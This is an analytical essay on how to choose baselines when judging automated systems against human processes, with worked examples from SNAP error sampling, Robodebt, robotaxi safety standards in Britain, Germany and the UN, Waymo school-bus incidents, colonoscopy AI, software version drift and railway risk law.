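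The latest national error rate, which USDA (2026) published in June, was 10.62%, down from 10.93% a year earlier, and represented $10.1 billion in errors. The rate includes honest mistakes by households and staff, so it is not a fraud rate.

Even this record has gaps, because Congress suspended the reviews during the pandemic and no rates exist for 2020 and 2021. APHSA's *Payment Error Rates* gives a national rate of 7.36% for 2019 and 11.54% for 2022. If a state with similar rates had introduced a new computer system in 2021, comparing those two years would suggest that the system had raised the error rate by more than half. But the pandemic also changed how offices worked, and the state could not separate the two effects without rates for the years in between.

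States review only about 1,000 SNAP cases a year on average, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 6% could easily measure anything from 4.5% to 7.5%. The real uncertainty may be larger, because SNAP measures errors in dollars and a few large ones can move the result. From October 2027, most states with high error rates will have to pay at least 5% of their benefit costs. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* argues that chance will help determine how much they pay.

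Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a new AI tool has worked. Suppose it reduced a state's share of wrong cases from 10% to 9%. If the state reviewed 1,000 cases before adopting the tool and 1,000 after, the measured change would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The state would need several years of data, or a larger sample, to distinguish the improvement from chance.

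Under federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, states draw a separate sample of "negative" cases, where they have refused or ended benefits, to find the wrongful refusals that the headline rate leaves out. An agency that wanted to automate both approvals and refusals would need both samples. Neither would include people who gave up before completing an application.

Random review can also miss an unlawful method that everyone uses. SNAP reviewers compare each payment with their understanding of the federal rules. If reviewers and caseworkers misunderstood a rule in the same way, as Australian officials did with income apportionment, the review would record no error.

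### Building a baseline before the switch

An agency can adapt SNAP's method while its staff are still making decisions, by having reviewers decide a sample of cases afresh. A practical version has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all decisions, including refusals and cases that nobody appealed.
2. Hide the original decision and give the rest of the file to an experienced officer.
3. Let the officer interview the person and request missing documents, because the file may not contain everything that matters.
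4. Compare the new decision with the original, and ask a panel to settle any differences.
5. Have a lawyer check the method, and record separately whether the person had a fair chance to respond.

The agency should also have two officers decide some of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, part of the measured error rate comes from their inconsistency. It should do all this soon after the original decisions, before people throw away their payslips or forget the details.

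This gives a baseline for the staff but doesn't show how the new system would have done on the same cases. To learn that, the agency can run the system silently. The software records a decision on every new application, but neither the caseworker nor the applicant sees it. Only the caseworker's decision takes effect, so nobody loses a benefit because of a software error during the test.

Suppose the county office does this for 10,000 applications, each either approved or denied. A panel can't examine them all, so it checks random samples of cases where the software and caseworkers agreed and cases where they disagreed.

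| | Same decision | Different decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Checked by the panel | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Caseworkers wrong, among those checked | 15 | 120 | |
| Software wrong, among those checked | 15 | 80 | |
| Estimated caseworker errors overall | 276 | 480 | 756 |
| Estimated software errors overall | 276 | 320 | 596 |

The estimated error rates are 7.6% for caseworkers and 6.0% for the software. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, but with only 200 of the disagreements checked, it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.7. The only reason the panel needs the cases where the two agreed is to measure the baseline, which includes an estimated 276 errors that both made.

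The Australian department could have run a similar test before Robodebt. It could have chosen 1,000 of its 866,857 discrepancies at random, asked officers to obtain payslips and work out the true debts, and compared those with the averaged debts. The sample would have been about a twentieth of the number of files that staff already reviewed each year, and large enough to estimate the share of false debts to within about three percentage points. The officers would also have needed legal advice, because without it they too might have apportioned income unlawfully.

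None of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations specifically requires an agency to measure its staff's error rate before automating their work. The commission did recommend that agencies document the assumptions and data behind proposals to save money by checking up on recipients. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and giving an official body the power to audit them.

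Both kinds of test have limits. Caseworkers who know about a test may take more care than usual, which would make the old process look better than it was. The agency can check for this by also sampling decisions made before it announced the test. A short test may miss seasonal work or unusual claims. Its results will also go out of date as rules and applicants change, which is one reason to keep some cases with staff after the switch.

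Silent running also can't show how people will respond to the new system, because they have no contact with it. Many of Robodebt's false debts arose after people missed a letter, misunderstood it or couldn't find old payslips. To measure those errors, an agency needs a small live trial. It would send the real letters to randomly chosen people, and an officer would establish what each person owes before anyone demands money.

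## Which comparator to choose, and whether matching it is enough

An office that runs its software silently alongside its caseworkers may find that the caseworkers get 7.6% of decisions wrong and the software 6.0%. The office still has to decide whether beating 7.6% is good enough. An applicant could object that a careful caseworker would have made far fewer mistakes, or that the law entitles her to a correct decision whatever the average error rate is.

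The same choice comes up in driving. Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year in a city and have 400 crashes. Drunk or distracted drivers cover 10 million of those miles and have 220 of the crashes. Sober, attentive drivers cover the other 90 million and have the other 180 crashes, 45 of them because they broke a traffic law, for example by speeding. Automatic emergency braking and other modern aids would prevent 30% of the sober drivers' crashes. A robotaxi company has 1.8 crashes per million miles on the same streets.

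| Comparator | Crashes per million miles | The robotaxis' rate is |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, including drunk and distracted ones | 4.0 | 55% lower |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Sober, attentive drivers who obey every traffic law | 1.5 | 20% higher |
| Sober, attentive drivers with modern aids | 1.4 | 29% higher |

The average driver is the right comparator for predicting total crashes if robotaxis replace a cross-section of all driving, but they may replace some kinds of driving more than others. If their passengers would otherwise have hired a sober taxi driver, the robotaxis prevent 0.2 crashes per million miles, not the 2.2 predicted by comparison with the average driver. If the passengers would have driven home drunk, at 22 crashes per million miles, the robotaxis prevent about 20.

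A sober, attentive driver is closer to what the law expects of drivers. Comparison with a driver who has modern aids matters to anyone deciding how to spend money on safety, because the aids may be cheaper than a robotaxi. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) makes a broader version of this point, listing speed limiters, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras as cheaper ways to prevent crashes. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. But a city can adopt such measures and also allow robotaxis, so a cheaper alternative is not in itself a reason to keep robotaxis out.

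The most important comparator for government decisions is the lawful process. If an agency only requires a system to match its staff's results, the system may copy an unlawful method from them. This could have happened in Australia if the government had judged Robodebt against officers who apportioned income.

The more demanding comparators also need better records. The rate for all drivers requires only total crashes and total miles. The rate for sober, attentive drivers requires splitting both totals by the driver's condition, and nobody logs how many miles people drive while drunk or looking at a phone. Drivers also have good reason not to admit after a crash that they were using a phone. If 60 of the 180 crashes attributed to attentive drivers really involved a phone, the attentive drivers' rate falls to about 1.3, assuming their mileage hardly changes. The robotaxis' rate is then 35%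 higher than the attentive drivers' rate instead of 10% lower.

### Railways and German roads

Under GAMAB, the "overall at least as good" principle from the railways, a new transport system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. Engineers can therefore accept slightly more risk from the doors, for example, if they reduce the risk from the signals by at least as much. The principle suits railways because they have long counted their accidents and can often find a comparable line, but it is much harder to apply to an office that never counted its errors.

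In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister said that matching human drivers was not enough, and that governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human driving. This condition is now known as a positive risk balance. The commission did not consider a lower total sufficient either. It also rejected offsetting one victim against another, and said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

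German law has not settled on one standard. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, found that one passage of the country's implementing regulation lets automated vehicles operate if they add no significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic. Another requires tests to show that automated vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. A third requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they can't rule out danger to life, a condition that, taken literally, no car could meet.

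### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without them.

A fleet can meet one aim and miss the other. In the invented city, robotaxis with 3.0 crashes per million miles would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would still crash more often than careful drivers. Robotaxis with 1.8 crashes per million miles could be safer than careful drivers and still make the roads more dangerous if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

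The wording followed years of disagreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation on the government's draft principles, proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. It argues that this is already above the level of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that imposing one would delay vehicles that might save lives.

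The department defines careful and competent driving by five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. Ten draft principles turn these into requirements and add others, such as staying within the limits the vehicle was designed for. Developers would submit evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads before a vehicle could drive itself. Britain's driving test agency has already adapted the framework its examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard, a human driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

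The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. Too few automated vehicles are on the road in Britain to produce a statistically robust result soon. The comparison would also need a baseline for each kind of road and area, and data collection problems in some police forces have made local figures unreliable. Crash statistics would arrive only after the government had authorised the vehicle.

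If developers compare their systems with human drivers, the draft would require them to use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That comparison is the third row of the table for the invented city. The robotaxis fail it, although they pass against drivers who are only sober and attentive. The draft doesn't explain how to find the crash rate of law-abiding drivers, and crash records don't separate them from everyone else.

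The approach therefore assumes, as the department openly states, that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is fairly reasonable for people, because an examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can take for granted that the person will recognise a flood or a police cordon. Software may pass the same test and fail at something the examiner never thought to include. Behaviour tests also can't measure a failure that happens once in a million miles. But they can detect dangerous driving before it hurts anyone, which a count of crashes can't.

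The government must also report each year on how the vehicles perform, so it will eventually have to compare outcomes. In a companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents proposed judging vehicles first by the quality of their design and testing, and comparing them with human drivers only once enough data had accumulated. Others objected to any comparison with human drivers, because the public expects trains and aircraft to be far safer than that.

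The Department for Transport also commissioned a study of what the public thinks the phrase means. For *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, separating drivers from non-drivers. The sample was not representative, so the results show the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

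Most participants supported the standard, but only once they understood it to be higher than the average driver's. Some found the words "careful and competent" vague, and one group couldn't agree whether they described the top 5% of drivers or half of them. Most participants who drove thought that most drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One rural non-driver didn't want a human standard at all, and a non-driver in Leicester thought automated cars deserved the leniency that people get after a single accident.

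The researchers recommend criteria that match "only the standard of the very best drivers". That is much stricter than the existing meaning of "competent and careful driver" in British law, which is the minimum expected of everyone who drives. Driving below that minimum is an offence. A developer could meet the legal minimum while the public believed it had met the higher standard.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

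In June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards approved global rules requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026. A parallel text covers other countries, including the United States, which would each decide whether to put it into domestic law.

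The UN text doesn't specify how safe a competent and careful driver is. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. A manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, have its safety management audited, and monitor its vehicles after sale. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a competently and carefully driven car would pose. Nolte and colleagues point out that it is unclear how such a definition would account for anything beyond accident totals.

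Manufacturers may end up choosing the comparator themselves. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it had applied the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would allow either a list of behaviours or a reference driver, which is a model of how a good driver would react. Two manufacturers could then meet the same rule with different evidence, and a regulator would have trouble telling whose cars were safer. The guidance was still under review in September.

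### Whether any improvement is enough

More than 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated cars were 10% safer than the average driver and did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths. Supporters of rapid deployment conclude that a regulator who waits for a safer car is letting those people die.

Kalra and Groves made an early quantitative case for this in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They modelled the effect of allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. In nearly every case, allowing them earlier saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. Cars that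 are only slightly safer than human drivers can save more lives overall because they start preventing deaths sooner and then improve.

The result depends on the cars continuing to improve, on people continuing to accept them after early crashes, and on the regulator knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Estimates of the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco differ more than threefold, so nobody could establish a 10% improvement there from the existing records. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous, the same decision would add about 400 deaths a year. So even a regulator who agrees that any real improvement is worth having has reason to ask for a larger margin when the baseline is poor.

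Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, raise a different objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that safety involves more than the net total of harm. A fleet can have a good average safety record and still drive negligently in particular situations. Courts don't excuse a taxi driver for running a red light and hitting someone just because the driver has had fewer crashes than most. A fleet can also injure people whom human drivers would not have injured, or move risk from its passengers to pedestrians.

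Suppose human drivers in a town injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Automated cars replace them and injure 30 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 40%, but pedestrian injuries rise by half, and the pedestrians never chose to ride in an automated car. Both GAMAB and a simple positive risk balance would allow this. The British draft probably wouldn't, because one of its principles is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

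Supporters of early deployment can answer that keeping human drivers also affects who gets hurt. In the same town, refusing the automated cars would leave 50 more occupants injured each year, and they have as much claim to protection as the ten extra pedestrians. The occupants are harder to picture because nobody can name the people a delayed technology would have saved. Waymo's record also doesn't show this kind of shift in who is injured so far. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's reports of 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than with human drivers.

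A regulator who accepts Koopman and Widen's argument can still allow imperfect cars on the road while treating each pattern of dangerous driving as a defect that the company must fix. The disagreement then depends largely on how long the fix takes. If a company can protect the pedestrians with a month's work, the good average is a poor excuse for not doing it, but the case for accepting the cars in the meantime is much stronger if the fix would take ten years.

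### One fault in every car

The Department for Transport cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. Replacing the drivers with software would not prevent 88% of collisions, because software makes its own errors. Zipper mentions self-driving cars that drove into floodwater and through a scene where police had their guns drawn. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations where automated vehicles crash or disengage are routine for people.

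An injury is no worse when a computer causes it through an error no person would make. But unfamiliar errors are harder for other people to avoid, since drivers and pedestrians learn to expect human mistakes. They are also harder to compare with past errors, because police forms have boxes for things people do, such as speeding and drink-driving, and old records are unlikely to have a category for driving into a police standoff.

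A fleet can also make the same mistake in many places at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped, blocking major intersections. A human driver who freezes at a dark traffic light holds up one intersection, while most other drivers carry on.

Annual averages can hide such an event. Suppose a fleet normally crashes 80% less often than people do. Then a faulty update raises its crash rate 20-fold, to four times the human rate, for the week it takes the company to fix it. Over the whole year, the fleet still crashes 73% less often than people. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because miles driven on the old software are weak evidence of how safe the new software is.

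Shared software is also easier to correct than millions of human drivers. A company that finds a fault can fix it in every car within days, provided the fix works.

### Waymo and the school buses

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers generally have to stop too, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the regulator opened its first investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. Waymo then announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles and said it had finished updating their software by mid-November.

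Most of the known violations happened after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked and what caused the later incidents.

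Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus tickets since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the number of tickets depends on how often someone sees a violation and reports it. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, is examining the Austin incidents separately. It describes one from 12 January 2026 in which the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Software and a person both contributed to this error, so a fair comparison has to count the remote staff as part of the new system.

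Six vehicles passed that bus, including the Waymo car, so Waymo could argue that its car did no worse than the traffic around it. We can't tell whether its cars pass stopped buses more or less often than people do without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. The car plainly fell short of what a careful and competent driver would do and of what the law requires.

No crash occurred, so the incident doesn't appear in crash-rate comparisons. A behaviour test that included a stopped school bus could have found the fault before a child was at risk. NHTSA is asking whether Waymo fixed a known defect, and the answer doesn't depend on how human drivers behave. So in practice, US regulators already require Waymo to do more than crash less often than human drivers on average.

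### More driving

Comparisons per mile also leave out changes in total driving. Robotaxis drive some miles empty, and passengers who can work or watch a film may take longer trips. Zipper calculates that if automated cars were 20% safer per mile and total driving grew by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

That calculation assumes that automated cars do all the driving. If people still drove half of the original miles themselves, crashes would increase more, by 14%. For every 100 miles driven before, people would drive 50 at the old crash rate and automated cars would drive 80 at four-fifths of it, causing as many crashes as 50 + 64 = 114 miles at the old rate. With the much larger reductions that Waymo reports, travel would have to grow enormously to cancel the benefit.

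Koopman prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile, which would include the effect of extra travel. But this measure would include only the risk of added trips and leave out their benefits, such as letting a blind person visit friends. Britain's second aim, that roads be safer than they would otherwise have been, also accounts for added travel, although the government would have to estimate how much people would have driven without the new vehicles.

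### Whether anyone accepted the old risk

GAMAB and similar rules rely on people having accepted the old process. If nobody measured its errors, they can't have known what they were accepting. Applicants to the county office never heard that caseworkers got 7.6% of decisions wrong, and some of those wrongly refused never learned that the refusal was a mistake. Applicants put up with the office because they needed food assistance and had nowhere else to apply.

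People may not have fully accepted even the risks of driving, which governments do measure. Participants in the British workshops generally knew little about collision rates. After seeing figures for deaths and serious injuries, those who already thought most drivers were careful found the numbers proportionate, while the others found them high.

If the only choice is between caseworkers who wrongly refuse 20% of eligible families and software that wrongly refuses 19%, the software is better for families, whether or not anyone ever accepted the 20%. That is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't make 19% tolerable. There may also have been other options, because a legislature that learned of the 20% might have paid for more caseworkers or better training.

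When legislators set up the office and funded it every year, they approved a procedure and a budget without seeing an error rate, so the developer can't cite their approval as acceptance of the old rate. Before the office could call the new rate acceptable, someone with the authority to set a limit would need to look at the 19% and agree to it.

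## What a safety claim can rest on once the old process is gone

Suppose the county office finds in its silent test that caseworkers get 7.6% of decisions wrong and the software 6.0%, and then lets the caseworkers go. Three years later the eligibility rules have changed, more applicants have irregular work, and the vendor has updated the software several times. The office still says that its software makes fewer mistakes than staff did, but it can't check this on current applications because no caseworkers are left to decide them. It can therefore no longer test premise 6 of the comparative argument, that the comparison stays valid after the switch.

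The county office's old process has stopped completely. In many hospitals the old process continues, but the same doctors also work with AI on some days, which may change how well they do without it. Sometimes there was no old process because the task is new. Robodebt, for example, pursued hundreds of thousands of smaller discrepancies that staff had chosen not to.

The table lists five things a safety claim can rest on in these situations.

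| Basis for the claim | Old process has stopped | People now work with AI | Task is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen baseline (the old error rate, measured once) | Available if someone measured it in time | Available if someone measured it before AI arrived | Not available |
| A random sample of cases that people still handle | Available if some staff stay | Available, but their skills may have changed | Shows only what people could do if asked |
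| Fixed test cases | Available | Available | Available, with no old result to compare |
| An absolute limit on harm | Available | Available | Available |
| Explicit risk analysis (estimating how failures could cause harm) | Available | Available | Available |

### How AI can change the people it is compared with

The best-known evidence that AI may change how people work without it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. The comparison was possible because, after the software was introduced, examinations were randomly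 assigned by date to be done with or without it.

They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

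The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive when it is off. But they compared two periods that also differed in other ways. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after AI arrived, 74% more than in the three months before. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, although attention could slip faster. A firmer test would be to keep some doctors from using the AI and check whether their detection rate fell too.

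Whatever caused the fall, it means that whether the AI seems to help depends on the baseline. Detection with the software is 2.9 points higher than in examinations without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier examinations. Either difference could be due to chance. A hospital that began measuring its doctors only after buying the software could make only the favourable comparison.

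AI can also make the people who use it better at their work, as it seems to have done at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. A baseline measured after AI arrives can therefore be too low or too high, and only a measurement taken beforehand can show which.

### Comparing each version with the last

Once the old process is gone, it is easiest to compare a new version of the software with the previous one, because developers can run both on the same cases. But small increases in errors can accumulate. If each version is allowed to make up to 5% more errors than the last, errors can rise by about 63% over ten updates (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

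| Updates since the switch | Software's error rate if each update is 5% worse | Caseworkers' old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 7.6% |

After five updates the software is no better than the caseworkers were, although every update passed.

The office probably wouldn't notice a 5% increase in the error rate from one version to the next. If the true error rate is about 6%, that increase adds only 0.3 percentage points, but checking 1,000 decisions from each version gives a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference. If the two versions were in fact equally good, the office would need to check about 98,000 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that small.

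Medical statisticians call this kind of drift biocreep. A drug passes a trial because it is not much worse than the established one, then becomes the comparator for the next drug, and so on until a drug no better than a placebo could pass. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated series of such trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next.

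Part of the reason is that a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has only about a 2.5% chance of passing a properly run non-inferiority trial, because the company has to rule out a loss that large. Ten such passes in a row would be very unlikely. The 63% is therefore the worst case the rule permits, and an office should not expect a loss that large. New versions of software may well improve on old ones.

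Many software developers don't test like drug companies, though. If a developer releases any version whose measured error rate is no more than 5% above the last one's, a version whose true error rate is exactly 5% higher passes about half the time. A developer who tries several versions and releases one that scored well will also tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. And biocreep did appear in the simulations when the comparator's performance changed between tests, which is likely to happen wherever applicants and rules change.

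The county office can no longer test the old caseworker process, but if it archives the original software, it can run that version and the tenth update on the same current applications. With 1,000 decisions from each, a rise from 6.0% to 9.8% would be well outside the margin of error. Because the original version beat the caseworkers in a direct comparison, the office can use it to compare the tenth update with them indirectly. This assumes that the original would still beat the caseworkers on today's applications, which nobody can verify.

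Many offices can't archive the software because they don't own it. Lee and colleagues point out that applications often depend on another company's language model, which the company may change without notice. An office can ask for a contract that guarantees notice of changes and continued access to the original model. Without notice, it may not know when to repeat its tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires a full risk assessment for any significant change to the railway. Anyone who decides that a change is too small to need one must also consider all the recent safety-related changes that they judged too small, since minor changes can add up to a significant one. The regulation also counts it as a reason for caution if nobody could monitor or reverse the change.

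### Baselines for the most capable AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models have a version of this problem because they often assess marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to what already exists. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for that comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

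Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people who attempted a dangerous task would succeed without modern AI, and each new model raises that number by one. The tenth model adds one success per 1,000 attempts when measured against a post-AI baseline, as did every model before it, but the ten models together have doubled the success rate relative to a pre-AI baseline. The paper warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

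It is reasonable to ask how much risk a new model adds when others are already available, and a post-AI baseline answers that question. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding one more model that has it may protect nobody. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 partly reflected this reasoning. It allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would then announce the change publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions limit how far one company can lower its safeguards in response to another, but they don't limit the total risk from all the models already released.

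A pre-AI baseline also gets harder to measure every year. Researchers can ask a control group to attempt a task without AI, but search engines now include AI-written answers, and the volunteers may have learned from AI before the study. The control group then performs better than people did in 2023, so the new model appears to help less than it actually does.

### Freezing the old baseline

An office that measured its staff's performance before the switch can keep using the result as a baseline. This takes almost no extra work, and unlike a comparison with the latest version, the baseline can't drift. But it can become outdated. The autopsy reviews found that major diagnostic errors fell by about 19% per decade after adjustment. At that rate, a hospital's ten-year-old baseline would overstate its doctors' current error rate by about 23%. An AI system that made 10% more errors than today's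 doctors would still make 11% fewer than the baseline.

A frozen baseline can also make a new system look worse than it is. A state that automated its SNAP decisions during the pandemic could have blamed the software for a rise in errors that was happening nationwide.

Researchers can correct for some of these changes if the old record separates types of case. Suppose caseworkers got 2% of simple applications and 10% of hard ones wrong, or 3.6% overall when four in five were simple. If half of the applications are now hard, the same caseworkers would be expected to get 6.0% wrong. Software that gets 5% wrong overall would have an error rate 39% higher than the old figure but 17% lower than the corrected one.

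The correction assumes that caseworkers would still get the same share of each type of case wrong. It can't account for a type of case that didn't exist when they left. If the legislature introduces a work requirement next year, no old record can show how often caseworkers would have misapplied it.

### Leaving some cases with people

The most direct way for an office to keep its baseline current is to keep sending a random sample of cases to people and audit their decisions the same way it audits the software's. This gives the office a permanent concurrent control, so the baseline adjusts automatically when applicants or rules change.

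The sample can be small compared with the whole workload. If the true rates were still 7.6% and 6.0%, the office would need about 3,900 audited decisions from each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an office that decides 100,000 applications a year, 3,900 is about 4% of the total. If a caseworker can decide 1,000 a year, the office would have to keep four caseworkers and pay for nearly 8,000 audits.

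The ethical objection is that the office would knowingly give some applicants the worse process. At those rates, its caseworkers would make about 62 more wrong decisions a year than the software would on the same applications. The office could avoid this by reversing the silent test it ran before the switch, so that caseworkers decide the sample but only the software's decisions take effect. However, caseworkers who know their decisions don't count may take less care. They also can't easily interview applicants for a decision that will have no effect, so their error rate may rise for a reason unrelated to their ability.

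In other fields the objection is much weaker, because nobody knows which process is better. Patients in the Polish centres who were examined without AI received what had been standard care a few months earlier.

Preserving the caseworkers' skill is a harder problem than the ethics. If the four caseworkers also use the software for their other work, the office may be measuring people whom the software has already changed, as in the colonoscopy study. If they never use it, they are doing a job that hardly exists elsewhere, with few colleagues to ask and no experienced staff to replace them when they retire. With only four people, one weak caseworker can noticeably shift the baseline. After ten years, the sample may show how well a small, isolated team decides applications rather than how well the old department did.

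Even so, such a team would show what would happen if the office had to go back to having people do the work, which is useful to know in practice. It would also give the office someone to call on if the software failed.

### Fixed test cases

An office can instead save a set of old cases with well-established answers and run every new version on them. If caseworkers decided the same cases before they left, the office can compare each version's error rate with theirs. Once the set is built, the tests take little work. Because the cases never change, a higher error rate must come from the software or randomness in its answers, not from a change in the applicants.

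The cases become outdated, as a frozen baseline does. The test also loses value if a developer trains the software on it or keeps adjusting the software until it passes. An office can slow this down by keeping most of the cases secret and replacing some each year, but the new cases have no caseworker scores. Like a driving test, a fixed set of cases can also miss failures that its designers didn't think to test for.

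German railway researchers are trying to work out what a good set of tests for a driverless train would contain. In *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien*, Fach, Zöllner and Schwencke (2026) start by defining the conditions in which the train has to work safely, including the track, its surroundings, the operating rules and the weather. They can then derive test scenarios from those conditions. The project runs until April 2027 and will produce a practical method but not a final set of tests, according to *ATO application scenarios* by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which is taking part.

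### Three ways to accept a risk in railway law

An absolute limit still applies once the old process is gone, because it never depended on that process. The difficulty is still finding someone with the authority to set one. Railways have solved part of that problem by law, and they have also decided when an old system is good enough to compare against.

Under Regulation 402/2013, whoever changes the railway can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways:

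1. They follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the danger when applied correctly.
2. They compare the new system with a reference system, an existing one with an acceptable safety record.
3. They make an explicit estimate of the risk and compare it with an official criterion.

They may choose any of these or combine them. An independent assessor checks the work but can't insist on a particular method.

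A reference system must have been "proven in-use to have an acceptable safety level" and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, connections to other systems, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. If it meets these conditions, the law treats the risks it covers as acceptable, and engineers can take their safety requirements from its safety analyses or accident records. Where the new system differs from the reference system, engineers must show that it is at least as safe.

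The county office's caseworkers would fail the first condition if nobody had ever checked their decisions, no matter how long they had been making them. Requiring that the old system would still get approval today is also stricter than GAMAB's "overall at least as good". A similar rule for welfare agencies would have excluded Australia's income apportionment, which was long-standing but generally unlawful.

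For explicit estimates, the regulation limits how often a technical function may fail. The limit is one failure per billion operating hours if a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people, and one per 10 million hours if it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

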